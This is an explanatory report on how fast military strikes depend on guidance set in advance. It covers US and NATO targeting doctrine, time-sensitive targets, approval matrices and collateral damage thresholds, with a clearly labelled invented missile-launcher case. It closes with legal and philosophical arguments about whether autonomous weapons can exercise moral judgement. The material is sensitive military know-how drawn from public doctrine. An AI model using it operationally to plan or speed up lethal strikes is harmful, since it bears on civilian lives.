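# How fast military strikes depend on guidance set in advance

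## Planned targets and targets of opportunity

Targeting is the process in which armed forces choose what to attack, decide the order and the means, and check the results. Military staffs divide it into deliberate and dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, they choose, check and schedule a target through a full planning cycle before the attack. In dynamic targeting, they use a compressed version of the same process for targets found or chosen too late for the current plan, which usually covers about 24 hours.

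A dynamic strike can go from first sighting to approval in minutes, but that time is a poor measure of the thought behind it. Weeks before a drone crew sees a missile launcher, a commander may have decided that launchers of that type take priority, how sure a crew must be that a vehicle is one, how much harm to civilians is acceptable and who may approve the attack. These decisions are advance guidance, which covers everything commanders fix before a target appears. The human judgement behind a fast strike is hard to locate because it comes partly from the officer who approves the strike and partly from the people who wrote the guidance earlier, without having seen the target. How much each contributes depends on the procedure, most of which is public.

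### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The standard account is the 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the manual the US armed services use to plan attacks together. A newer edition came out in 2024, but outsiders cannot read it because opening the current manuals online requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025. The broad design seems unchanged, as the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still lists the same phases, and the same steps for fast attacks, under the same names.

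The targeting cycle has six phases. In phase 1, the joint force commander, who is in charge of all services in an operation, turns direction from the President and the Secretary of Defense into objectives. The commander issues targeting guidance with the objectives, covering priorities, criteria for identifying targets and the decisions that subordinates may make.

Phase 2 is target development. Analysts start with a whole system, such as an air defence network with its radars, missile sites, airfields and command links. They look for the parts the system cannot do without and open an electronic folder on each candidate target. Each candidate must then pass validation, a check that it serves the commander's objectives and that forces may attack it under the law and the rules of engagement (orders stating when, against whom and with what limits a force may use weapons). A target that passes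 goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if attacking it is subject to conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list. The services then nominate the targets they want attacked in the coming period, and staff merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to the vulnerable parts of each target and estimate what each weapon would do. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians with a repeatable method called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that the decision to strike, or to send the question up to a higher commander, must not rest on the casualty estimate alone.

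In phase 4, the commander's decision, planners assign aircraft, munitions and sensors to targets and submit the draft list to the commander, who approves, rejects or amends it. The draft may hold more targets than the force can attack in the period, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The phase ends when the air, land and maritime components issue orders to their units.

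In phase 5, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. Dynamic targeting takes place in this phase because the enemy moves and circumstances change while units are doing this work. In phase 6, combat assessment, staff assess how the attacks affected the targets and whether they advanced the objectives, then use their findings in the next round.

The phases overlap in practice, and staffs often run several at once. But fast strikes depend heavily on phases 1 to 4, which, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, produce the commander's guidance for all targeting, both deliberate and dynamic. A dynamic strike therefore begins in phase 5 with the products of the earlier phases already available, though staffs may not have worked on the particular target. Some of those products can be old, because regional commands keep databases of possible targets for wars that have not started.

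NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has six phases with almost the same content as those in US doctrine. The differences arise largely because NATO is an alliance. The North Atlantic Council, where member governments decide together, approves broad sets of targets, and commanders select from within them. Each government can also restrict what its own forces take part in, and the United States has formally reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition targeting. NATO also excludes some fighting from both planned and dynamic targeting, such as when infantry run into the enemy at a street corner. It calls fighting that moves too fast for even the dynamic process "combat engagement", and it treats self-defence as another separate category.

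### Four kinds of target

Deliberate targeting produces two kinds of planned targets. A scheduled target has a set time of attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of a bridge that ground forces want destroyed at a particular moment to close a trap. An on-call target has a planned attack with no set time, but the commander expects to locate it in time to carry out the plan. A loaded Scud launcher, a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile, can be an on-call target. A sample NATO table lists in advance who can approve an attack on such a launcher and includes an instruction to strike at once if the launcher is in range of NATO forces or key infrastructure.

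Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which are also of two kinds. An unscheduled target is one that the staff already know about and have on a list, but have not chosen for attack in the current cycle. Perhaps nobody nominated it, other targets took priority, or nobody expected to be able to reach it. An example is a long-sought enemy leader whose location has just been discovered, provided the staff had planned no action against him for that period. An unanticipated target is on no list, because the staff did not know about it or did not expect it in the area. An example is a newly detected ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force.

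The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the leader and the ship as examples of time-sensitive targets. A time-sensitive target is a target or type of target that the joint force commander has declared important enough to need an immediate response, and it can be any of the four kinds. This report sorted the two examples above by applying the definitions.

| Kind of target | Already on a target list? | Attack planned in this cycle? | Time of attack set? |
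|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On-call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unscheduled | Yes | No | No |
| Unanticipated | No | No | No |

Three of the four kinds of target have been through target development before the day of the strike. An unscheduled target has already been validated but has no place in the day's plan. Targets in the bottom row are the only kind for which the force starts without any earlier decision about the object itself.

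Even a strike on a target of opportunity may draw on earlier planning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want commanders to anticipate time-sensitive targets fully and plan for them in advance, yet one of their examples is a ship that has only just been detected. These are consistent if commanders plan for that type of ship without knowing that this particular one will appear. Much of what advance guidance can do for a fast strike depends on this distinction. The commander has already made a judgement about the type, but someone else must later decide, with less time, whether the object on the screen belongs to it.

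### What "dynamic" does not mean

Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in when in the planning a force identifies and deals with a target. The U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to equate "deliberate" with fixed targets and "dynamic" with mobile ones, because its planning cycle is flexible enough to schedule attacks on most mobile targets. A fixed target such as the bridge can also require dynamic targeting. If the enemy column advances faster than expected and is about to cross, the planned strike will come too late. The ground commander wants the bridge destroyed immediately, and the force uses dynamic targeting to make that change.

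On-call targets blur the line between deliberate and dynamic targeting, since staffs plan the attack by the deliberate method and normally carry it out by the dynamic one. Rodriguez (2024), a US Army warrant officer, worries about a related confusion in *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*: leaders sometimes think all targeting is dynamic and lose sight of it as a way of planning in detail. This is one officer's observation, given without figures, but the error is understandable because people watch the fast part of targeting.

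### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

Within phase 5, staffs and crews work through six steps, and each has to produce something that the next one needs.

The *find* step begins when a sensor detects an object that meets enough of the criteria to deserve a closer look. Staff then decide whether it matches a target with an existing plan, needs dynamic targeting now, or can wait for the deliberate process. If it is not a target, they drop it or add it to the no-strike list. If they cannot tell, they keep looking. The step produces a potential target put forward for further work.

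The *fix* step produces three results. The first is positive identification, which is confirmation by observation, to the required degree of certainty, that the object or person is what the attacker believes it to be. The second is a location precise enough for an attack. The third is an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed, which determines how quickly the remaining steps must be completed.

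During *Track*, the watchers must observe the target continuously and keep updating their estimate of the time remaining. This step also needs an order of priority for sensors, because another task may need the same drone. If the watchers lose the target, they generally have to fix it again and may also have to find it again.

The fourth step, called *target*, ends with the decision whether to attack. Staff must first validate the target, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon, prepare target data in a form the weapon system can use, and make sure that no friendly forces are in the way. A commander with engagement authority, the power to approve an attack on that kind of target, then approves or refuses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can take a long time because it has so many requirements. Staff may start it before the earlier steps are finished.

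Validation at this point includes a check against the law of armed conflict, and three of that law's principles recur throughout any discussion of targeting:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: attackers may not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
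- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to break either of the other two principles.

Allies broadly agree on these principles but disagree about their wording. The United States, for instance, entered a reservation to NATO's wording of distinction, arguing that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack.

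In the *engage* step, the crew receives and understands the order, then carries out the attack. Identification continues throughout the engagement, as crews and controllers check for any change that would affect the decision. The *assess* step gives a first estimate of whether the weapon hit and what it did. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack, but the fuller evaluation waits for phase 6. NATO adds an "exploit" step before assessment, for openings that a strike creates.

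One aircraft can sometimes do nearly all of this. If it carries both sensors and weapons, its crew may find and fix a target almost at once, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that coordination and approval will then be much shorter. The same general standards of rigour apply to dynamic targets, but in the shorter time staff may learn less about them before the weapon is released than they would about a planned target.

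The term "dynamic targeting" causes some confusion because it names both the category of late-found targets and these six steps, which planned targets also go through. For a planned target, the steps serve to confirm earlier decisions, but they sometimes lead to a change or cancellation. The objective may have shifted since the plan, the target may have moved, or the attack may now interfere with another friendly operation. The last people in the chain therefore check other people's decisions when a target is scheduled, but must apply the criteria and decide for themselves when it is unanticipated.

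A 2003 operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan fell between planned targets and targets of opportunity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recount it from an article by five military authors. Combined Joint Task Force 180, the headquarters in charge, had chosen a target for a lethal strike and used intercepts, informants and imagery to follow it until analysts could see a pattern in its movements. Its teams warned civilians by radio to avoid the area, and its press officers drafted their releases, but no one had set a date for the strike. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Staff used imagery to assess the likely collateral damage against the requirements of US Central Command, the regional headquarters. An AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and fired. The task force assessed that the strike killed eight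 enemy personnel.

This was effectively an on-call target. The choice of target and the limits on harm had been set long before that night. The remaining steps were to recognise the target, apply the damage rules to the place where it had appeared, and approve the strike. The published account omits who gave approval and how long that took. Later the same evening, a drone on a scheduled flight spotted about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and the staff used the sighting to plan further attacks.

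## What commanders decide before a fast strike

The staff who estimated the likely damage on the night of the Sami Ghar strike applied requirements that US Central Command had already written. Commanders write many such instructions, in several documents, for people who will have only minutes to act. The broadest go into the operation plan or order. An air headquarters adds a directive with priorities, rules of engagement and acceptable levels of risk. Aircrews also receive "special instructions" with their orders, on how to identify aircraft and when to engage. Staff revise these instructions as needed, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide.

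The detailed US procedures are not public. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual that the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force share, has restricted distribution. The best public example is the sample table in NATO doctrine, which has one row for each type of time-sensitive target and shows most of the instruments side by side.

### Which targets come first

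Only the joint force commander can declare a target or a type of target time-sensitive, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the commander to weigh and accept the extra risk of a hurried attack first. By making the declaration, the commander has already agreed to divert a drone or a strike aircraft from another job. Typical candidates are enemy leaders, rocket launchers, mobile long-range air defence missiles, weapons of mass destruction and mobile command posts.

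The land, air and maritime commanders under the joint force commander can nominate targets as time-sensitive. If the joint force commander turns one down, they may still treat it as "component-critical" and ask for a fast attack, but at a lower priority. NATO advises commanders to keep the number of time-sensitive categories small, because priorities are of little use if every target is urgent.

NATO's sample table ranks five types of target and gives each a letter. An "I" means the target comes before everything in the day's plan, and an "A" means forces should attack as soon as they can without disrupting planned attacks on priority targets. Air defence missiles and two kinds of loaded ballistic missile launcher have an "I", while political and military leaders have an "A". If a duty officer finds one of these launchers and a general at the same time but has only one aircraft to send, the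 officer can send it to the launcher without asking anyone.

Ground forces have their own version of the priority list. A high-value target is one the enemy commander needs for his plan, and a high-payoff target is one whose loss would significantly help the unit's own plan succeed. A unit ranks its high-payoff targets by their worth, whether or not it can find them. If it can't find a target, it asks the next higher headquarters to look for it.

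Army staffs then draw up two more tables. The first contains target selection standards, which state how accurate a location must be, how recent the report must be and what the target must be doing. In an invented example, the standard for a rocket launcher requires a location accurate to within 100 metres, reported within the last ten minutes, with the launcher stationary. A report 25 minutes old fails, however certain the observer was. The unit treats it as a hint that a target may be near and does not fire. The standards therefore largely test the report, and a unit can apply them without judging whether the launcher is worth attacking.

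The second table, the attack guidance matrix, lists which targets the commander wants attacked, when, with what weapon and to what effect, such as destroying a battery or only stopping it from firing for an hour. The U.S. Army's 2010 field manual *FM 3-60* includes sample formats for the priority list and the selection standards. With all three documents, artillery officers can look up most of what they need to turn a report into a firing order. Under NATO's rules, the target must also meet all legal requirements and the limits on collateral damage before anyone fires.

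### What counts as the target

The joint force commander sets the minimum standard for positive identification. The standard can vary with the type of target and the place, and in a city the commander may want several sensors or sources to agree. NATO's sample table has a column for identification, but it lists only which staff sections must contribute, not how sure they must be. Missiles require both intelligence and operations, while leaders require intelligence alone.

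The U.S. Air Force identifies objects on the battlefield at three levels. Operators establish whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is and, if possible, what it is about to do. Each level helps them apply a different part of the guidance set in advance. Knowing the type lets them find the target's place on the priority list, and knowing the intent may lead them to reclassify an ordinary target as time-sensitive.

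The joint force commander can ask the intelligence agencies for a further opinion, before validation, on a planned target that analysts could easily mistake for something else. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this vetting and want it used sparingly, because the agencies have limited capacity. The replies do not bind the commander or shift any of the risk of the strike onto the agencies.

Allies disagree on what to do when they are unsure whether a target is civilian. Under NATO's text, staff are to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption for persons or objects and that a presumption might require more certainty than combat allows. Two crews in the same coalition could therefore start from different assumptions about the same barn, unless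 the commander's standard is exact enough to override them.

### What the force may attack

Governments approve their forces' rules of engagement, and the North Atlantic Council approves NATO's. In a US air headquarters, the strategy staff work with a military lawyer to draft proposed rules. NATO numbers its rules, so the sample table lists only "231" for a missile launcher and "183, 255" for political leaders. The US Air Force holds the air commander's staff, subordinate headquarters and crews jointly responsible for compliance, so a pilot cannot leave compliance to the officer who gave the order.

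NATO's Council chooses target sets before the rules are decided, and its choice also limits time-sensitive targets. An illustrative list has 24 sets, including missiles, electric power, the general public, and friendly or neutral media. The public and the media are on the list because NATO also counts broadcasts and other non-lethal measures as targeting. Once a set is approved, staff may consider what is in it, but forces may attack a civilian facility in that set only if the facility has lost its legal protection.

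Staff continuously update the no-strike list, a record of protected objects. The law protects some of them, and others are listed because an attack would damage relations with another country or with the local population. The people on duty can check the list to see whether anything near a target is off limits.

NATO and the United States also disagree about what takes an object off the list. If the enemy uses a hospital as a command post, NATO's text requires evidence that the building no longer works as a hospital before it comes off. The United States rejects this, arguing that an enemy could then protect a headquarters by leaving a few patients in the building.

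The conditions on a restricted target are in its electronic folder, and a unit that wants to exceed them must ask the headquarters that imposed them. These conditions often protect the attacker's own interests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of remote phone towers that the enemy uses, where an attack might also cut off friendly phones.

### How much harm, and who may approve it

The method for estimating collateral damage has five levels. In slides on targeting, Van Hoofstat (2018) pairs the first four with shrinking distances, from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4. At level 5 the staff estimate casualties. In her example, the estimate for a strike on a headquarters is 250 casualties by day and 12 by night with the same weapon, so the target card permits an attack only at night. Planners can use an estimate this way when they can choose the hour, but in a fast strike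 the timing usually depends on the target.

Under a casualty threshold, a subordinate may approve a strike if the expected number of civilian deaths is no higher than a preset limit. Above that limit, the decision goes to a higher authority or the strike is barred. Critics say this reduces a legal judgement to arithmetic. In the US system, regional commanders normally define in their plans and rules which targets are "sensitive", and those go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A target can be both sensitive and time-sensitive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a ballistic missile site where the expected damage exceeds the limit. In such cases, the most urgent decisions have to go through the longest approval process.

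NATO's sample table authorises damage up to level 5 for ballistic missile launchers and political leaders, and up to level 4 for air defence missiles and military leaders. If NATO's scale is the one in Van Hoofstat's slides, the "5" means a strike can go ahead even where staff have had to estimate casualties. It is not a number of deaths, so a commander who wants a numerical limit has to set it separately.

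An approval matrix sets out who can approve an attack on each type of target. In the sample, a component commander (such as the head of the air force in the operation) can approve attacks on air defence missiles and military leaders. Attacks on ballistic missile launchers need the joint commander's approval, and attacks on political leaders need that of NATO's Supreme Commander in Europe. Air defence missiles therefore have the highest priority but are among the targets with the lowest approval level. This makes sense if priority reflects urgency and approval level reflects political risk. Air defence missiles threaten the day's flying, but attacking one is unlikely to cause a political crisis, whereas killing a head of government might.

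NATO wants commanders to delegate engagement authority to the lowest practical level, but accepts that they may have to keep it for political reasons. Even after NATO approves a strike, a member government's own approving officer can withhold the aircraft.

The U.S. Air Force would give the authority to strike to whichever post has the best information and a direct line to the crew. The air commander can delegate it to the director or the chief of combat operations at the air operations centre, and in some cases to the crew, who must meet set criteria before releasing a weapon. On planned missions the crew normally hold it already. If they took off without a specified target, they may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, also treats delegation and changes in process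 and culture as conditions of speed, and says new technology alone will not be enough.

### How much risk to accept

The commander's tolerance for risk is the vaguest part of the guidance commanders set in advance. It may be a sentence in a directive or a single word in a table. When time is running out and coordination isn't finished, people use it to weigh the danger of letting the target escape against the dangers of hitting civilians or friendly troops, having two units attack the same target, using an unsuitable weapon, or leaving planned missions without aircraft.

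The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest that in a major campaign a commander may accept more risk to civilians and friendly forces in order to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the same risk may call for slower, more detailed coordination. They want the commander to explain this trade-off well enough for an officer on the scene to act on the intent behind it. When a new target appears, the U.S. Air Force expects its people to judge acceptable risk from the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and their own experience.

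### Deciding early without skipping steps

Commanders do all this preparation so that they can strike quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the key to attacking time-sensitive targets successfully is doing "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". Some of the preparation is physical, such as keeping armed aircraft on alert or loading bombs on fighters assigned to defensive patrols. Air planners also mark out areas where crews can attack with less coordination.

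According to the U.S. Air Force, dynamic targeting, used for fast strikes, involves the same steps as deliberate targeting, used for planned ones, but with different timing. The people on duty still have to make every check, from validating the target to estimating civilian harm. They save time by doing several checks at once, using criteria set in advance.

That statement is from the edition of the targeting manual that the service replaced on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition adds requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm, and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process, not a type of mission. Neither change suggests that the service has moved away from the older position.

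The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force disagree less than they seem to, because they address different parts of a decision. A commander can decide in advance how many expected deaths require a general's approval, but nobody can count the bystanders until the launcher has stopped.

Fast strikes go through the same steps as planned ones, but people may give each step less care. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that crews may attack dynamic targets with less thought about fuse settings or the direction of attack, and with whatever bombs the nearest aircraft is carrying. It says this can raise the risk of failure, collateral damage and harm to friendly troops. It also warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can lose sight of the objectives and fall into "blind target servicing", working through targets just because they are there.

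### An invented case: a launcher and 18 minutes

The following case is invented, including every number in it. Three weeks into a war, a drone crew see a truck stop in a field. It may be a ballistic missile launcher. Analysts have studied the enemy's drills and reckon that a launcher crew take about 18 minutes to set up, fire and leave. The joint force commander's approval matrix is short:

| Type of target | No civilian deaths expected | 1 to 5 expected | More than 5 expected |
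|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded ballistic missile launcher | Chief of combat operations | Joint force commander | Secretary of Defense |
| Other listed military vehicle | Air commander | Joint force commander | No fast strike |
| Type not on any list | Joint force commander | No fast strike | No fast strike |

If nothing goes wrong, the bomb hits in minute 16. These are the decisions behind it:

| Step | Who decided what before the truck appeared | Who decides what after it appears |
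|---|---|---|
| Find (minutes 0–2) | Joint force commander, first day of the war: loaded launchers are time-sensitive. Intelligence staff, last week: watch this valley. | Drone crew: the truck deserves a closer look. |
| Fix (2–6) | Joint force commander, first day: two independent sources must agree. Analysts, before the war: allow 18 minutes. | Analysts: video and radar agree that it is a launcher with a missile on it, the location is precise enough, and 12 minutes remain. |
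| Track (from 6) | Joint force commander, first day: launchers come before all planned targets. | Duty officer: move a second drone here from a planned task. |
| Target (6–13) | Government, before the war: the rules of engagement permit attacks on missile forces. Joint force commander, first day: the approval matrix. Air planners, yesterday: keep two armed aircraft nearby. Staff, this morning: the current no-strike and restricted lists. | Targeting officer and lawyer: the target is valid, with no listed site near it. Analysts: no civilian deaths expected. Weapons officer: one guided bomb. Air controller: no friendly forces in the way. Chief of combat operations, minute 13: approved. |
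| Engage (13–16) | Air commander, in this week's special instructions: hold fire and report if the scene changes. | Pilot: nothing has changed, so release the bomb. |
| Assess (from 16) | Joint force commander, first day: a second attack may follow a confirmed miss. | Drone crew: a hit. Duty officer: no second attack. |

The decisions in the middle column came before anyone had seen this truck, and they cover launchers, valleys and aircraft in general. The decisions on the right are mostly findings of fact. The most important is the analysts' finding in the fix step that the truck is a loaded launcher, because the truck's priority, the rule of engagement and the chief's authority all depend on it. If the analysts are wrong, the chief will follow the commander's guidance correctly but apply it to a truck that isn't a loaded launcher.

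Suppose that in minute 9 a bus breaks down beside the launcher. The truck is still a launcher, still has top priority and is still a lawful kind of target. But the analysts now expect about 20 civilian deaths, so under the matrix the decision passes from the chief of combat operations to the Secretary of Defense. The bomb needs three minutes from approval to impact, so a decision must come by minute 15, six minutes after the bus breaks down.

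Several questions that the guidance had settled are open again. The analysts must work out how many people are on the bus and whether they are getting off, while the weapons officer looks for a smaller bomb or another angle of attack. If that lowers the estimate to four expected deaths, the joint force commander can decide, and if the bus drives away, the chief can. Whoever decides must weigh the danger to the passengers against the harm the missile is likely to do, which depends on its warhead and target. The commander's statement on risk may help, especially if it covers chemical warheads, but it can't settle the question. Even at four expected deaths, the matrix determines only who must decide. If nobody with the authority decides by minute 15, the launcher will fire.

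If the bus had arrived in minute 14, the chief would already have approved the strike, but on an estimate of no civilian deaths, so the pilot would have had to hold fire and report.

The second change removes the bus and makes the vehicle a military truck that no analyst recognises, with six sealed tubes on its back. The truck is on no list, so the joint force commander's promise to divert drones and aircraft does not apply, and the duty officer has to decide whether the truck is worth either. The two sources may agree about what the truck looks like without showing what it does. Without knowing what is in the tubes, the weapons officer cannot say what a bomb would set off, so the harm estimate is unreliable. Somebody must also explain how destroying the truck would serve the commander's objectives. All of this goes to the joint force commander in person.

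A NATO commander could declare the truck time-sensitive if it belonged to an approved target set, such as missiles. If it belonged to none, the request would have to go through the Supreme Commander to the North Atlantic Council, which is unlikely to answer in 18 minutes. Unless the truck starts firing at friendly forces, which would raise the separate question of self-defence, the staff will probably follow it, open a target folder and pass it to the deliberate targeting process, and its type may be added to the matrix by the following week.

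### From a named target to a general rule

The unknown truck and the launcher are at different points on a scale. As a type that planners had prepared for, with aircraft waiting, the launcher was in effect an on-call target. The truck was an unanticipated one. Across the four kinds of target, guidance goes from decisions about one particular object to criteria that would fit thousands. Doctrine does not set this out in a table, but the entries below follow from its definitions:

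| Question | Scheduled | On-call | Unscheduled | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a valid target? | Settled, then confirmed | Settled, then confirmed | Settled, then confirmed | Open |
| Which weapon? | Settled | Largely settled | Open | Open |
| When? | Settled | Open | Open | Open |
| How much civilian harm? | Estimated for the planned time and place | Estimated again where it appears | Open, though the folder may help | Open |
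| Who approves? | Already approved | The officer named in the plan or matrix | The officer named for its type | The officer named for its type, if the type is listed |

Guidance for a scheduled target can be as specific as Van Hoofstat's card, which lists the building, bomb, purpose and time of day. For an on-call target, whoever is on duty must make a new estimate of the harm, as the staff did at Sami Ghar.

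An unscheduled target has a folder and any restrictions that staff have attached. It isn't assigned an aircraft or ranked against the day's other work until a change in priority, access or permission brings it forward.

For an unanticipated target, the people on duty have the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and a method for estimating harm, none of which refers to that specific target. The standard of preparation is also more flexible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, and in a fast strike the people on duty must judge when they have enough.

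How much the last column leaves open depends on whether anyone has already considered that type of target. If the commander has declared ships carrying weapons of mass destruction to be time-sensitive targets, a patrol crew that detects one knows at once that it outranks their other tasks and who can approve an attack. The crew still has to establish what the ship is carrying.

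## Which judgements can be written down as rules

The patrol crew can look up the ship's priority but not its cargo. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards. Legislators fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, first the driver and perhaps later a judge decides what it requires in each case. An approval matrix is a set of rules, while proportionality is a standard because no treaty fixes how many deaths are "excessive".

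### When a rule is worth writing

The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between rules and standards largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to create because someone has to work out the answers beforehand, while a standard costs more to use because everyone who applies it has to work out the answer again. Rules are therefore more worthwhile when similar cases recur often. If *F* is the extra cost of drafting the rule, *s* the saving each time someone applies it and *n* the number of cases, the rule is worth writing when *n* × *s* exceeds *F*.

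Commanders have good reason to write rules even for events they expect to see only a few times, because an hour of staff time matters less in peacetime than an hour during a strike. Suppose, hypothetically, that a staff spends 300 hours writing identification criteria for missile launchers, and the criteria save crews half an hour per launcher. It would take 600 launchers to save as many hours as the staff spent, which is more than many wars would produce. The criteria could still be worth writing, because a launcher may stay in place for less than half an hour.

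A rule is overinclusive if it catches cases its drafters would have wanted to leave out, and underinclusive if it misses cases they would have wanted to catch. If *e* is the extra loss per case from such errors, the rule is worth writing when *n* × (*s* − *e*) is greater than *F*. If *e* is larger than *s*, more cases make the rule worse. Drafters can lower *e* by adding exceptions, since a rule can be as complicated as they like (Kaplow keeps the question of complexity separate from the choice between rules and standards), but the rule then takes longer to write and to read.

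Rules work well for identifying types of equipment, because launchers of one model look alike and analysts can study them for years. Errors come mostly from decoys and civilian trucks with a similar outline. People are harder to identify by rule, because a general in a civilian car has no outline that a crew could look up.

Hostile intent is even harder to write down as a rule. US rules of engagement define it as the threat of imminent use of force, which is a standard, and commanders are tempted to turn it into a list of signs. Suppose the guidance treats anyone digging beside a supply road at night as someone laying a bomb. A rule looks worthwhile because the case comes up every night, but farmers whose turn for irrigation water comes after dark also dig then, and bomb-layers who learn of the rule will switch to digging by day. The drafters can add an exception for people with farm tools,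 but bomb-layers can carry those too. The enemy wants to make *e* as large as possible, and can change these signs much more easily than a launcher's designers can change its shape. Such signs are safer as reasons to look more closely than as grounds for firing.

Proportionality is hard to write down as a rule for a different reason. It requires comparing the harm expected from an attack with the attack's military advantage. Collateral damage estimation already partly codifies the harm, but the advantage depends on what the target is doing, what else is happening in the battle and whether there is another way to stop the target. Each of these circumstances may recur, but the combination seldom does. Deaths and military advantage also have no common unit.

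Timing also limits which judgements can be written down as rules, because a commander can settle the legal character of a type of target in advance but cannot pick out the individual target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) describes target selection as gradually narrowing a pool of candidates, but argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack. Sari divides that duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and picking out the individual target.

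Proportionality also cannot be judged until the target has been verified as a military objective, because the rule against excessive harm applies only to attacks on military objectives. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter view of weapons that find their own targets, requiring the operator to complete the verification before launch. If Sari is right that this is impossible for a target known only by category, it is also impossible for a commander writing guidance for people to follow. Better drafting would not help, because the commander would still lack a fact about a later moment.

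### The claim that moral judgement has no complete code

Some philosophers think the obstacle goes deeper than missing facts. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that a weapon working from programmed instructions could never exercise moral judgement, however good the technology became. The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, set out the argument in three lines:

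1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise draws on a long line of moral philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979 that any code of conduct, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. On his view, a consideration that favours an act in one situation may count against it in another. For example, the likelihood of panicking the enemy usually favours an attack, but counts against it if the panicked soldiers might shoot prisoners they are guarding. Other philosophers accept general principles but say that people need moral judgement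 to apply them, so the principles cannot replace that judgement.

Danaher does not find this conclusive, because he doubts that anyone could prove the second premise firmly enough to settle a policy and thinks the first overlooks machine learning, in which a system infers its own principles from examples without a programmer listing them. His objection to the first premise has little force for military guidance, because an approval matrix and a set of rules of engagement are exactly the kind of written instructions the argument is about. The argument therefore applies more securely to this guidance than to the machines it was meant for. If the second premise holds, no commander can write guidance that answers every moral question about later strikes, although the people who apply it can still use their own judgement.

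How much this matters depends on how often the gap in the code leads to a wrong strike. Danaher, following the three philosophers, distinguishes three kinds of mistake. A decision-maker may get the facts wrong, weigh them wrongly, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. Written guidance probably helps most with the first and third, for example by requiring a second source or an aircraft on alert. In Danaher's invented example, a soldier of sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Across 100 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrong targets. A defender of strict guidance could compare an officer who follows a checklist with one who trusts his experience in the same way.

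Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not ask for an absolute ban, and they accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection. They also argue that people who kill in war must act for the right moral reasons. That seems a lot to ask of soldiers. An officer who approves an attack solely because the matrix allows it has a thin reason, though perhaps a sufficient one if he has grounds to trust whoever wrote the matrix.

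### A legal duty to decide each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, reach a similar conclusion through law. Their starting point is administrative law, which governs how officials use public power. In a talk to government experts in Geneva, Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, gave the reasoning step by step:

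1. Most modern wars set a state against an armed group in a place where no government can protect the civilians. The attacking state decides those civilians' fate, so it is exercising power over individuals as well as fighting an enemy.
2. Officials who exercise such power must consider each case on its merits. They may not "fetter" their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance to a fixed answer.
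3. The law of armed conflict contains a similar duty, because it requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. That care has to last until the moment before firing.
4. A weapon that works from a program written earlier cannot meet this duty, because its programmers have already bound the decision.
5. Such a weapon may therefore not make the final decision to attack.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty in the second step. Officials owe it to each person, as a matter of respect, to consider that person's case, and they make better decisions over time if they can adjust to circumstances that nobody foresaw.

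The first step is the easiest to dispute. It fits a campaign of air strikes against an insurgent group much better than a war between two armies, which is where mobile ballistic missile launchers are mainly found. Lieblich also concedes that the law of armed conflict does not refer directly to administrative law. Treaty law clearly includes the duty of constant care, but governments need not accept his reading of it as a duty of continuous discretion.

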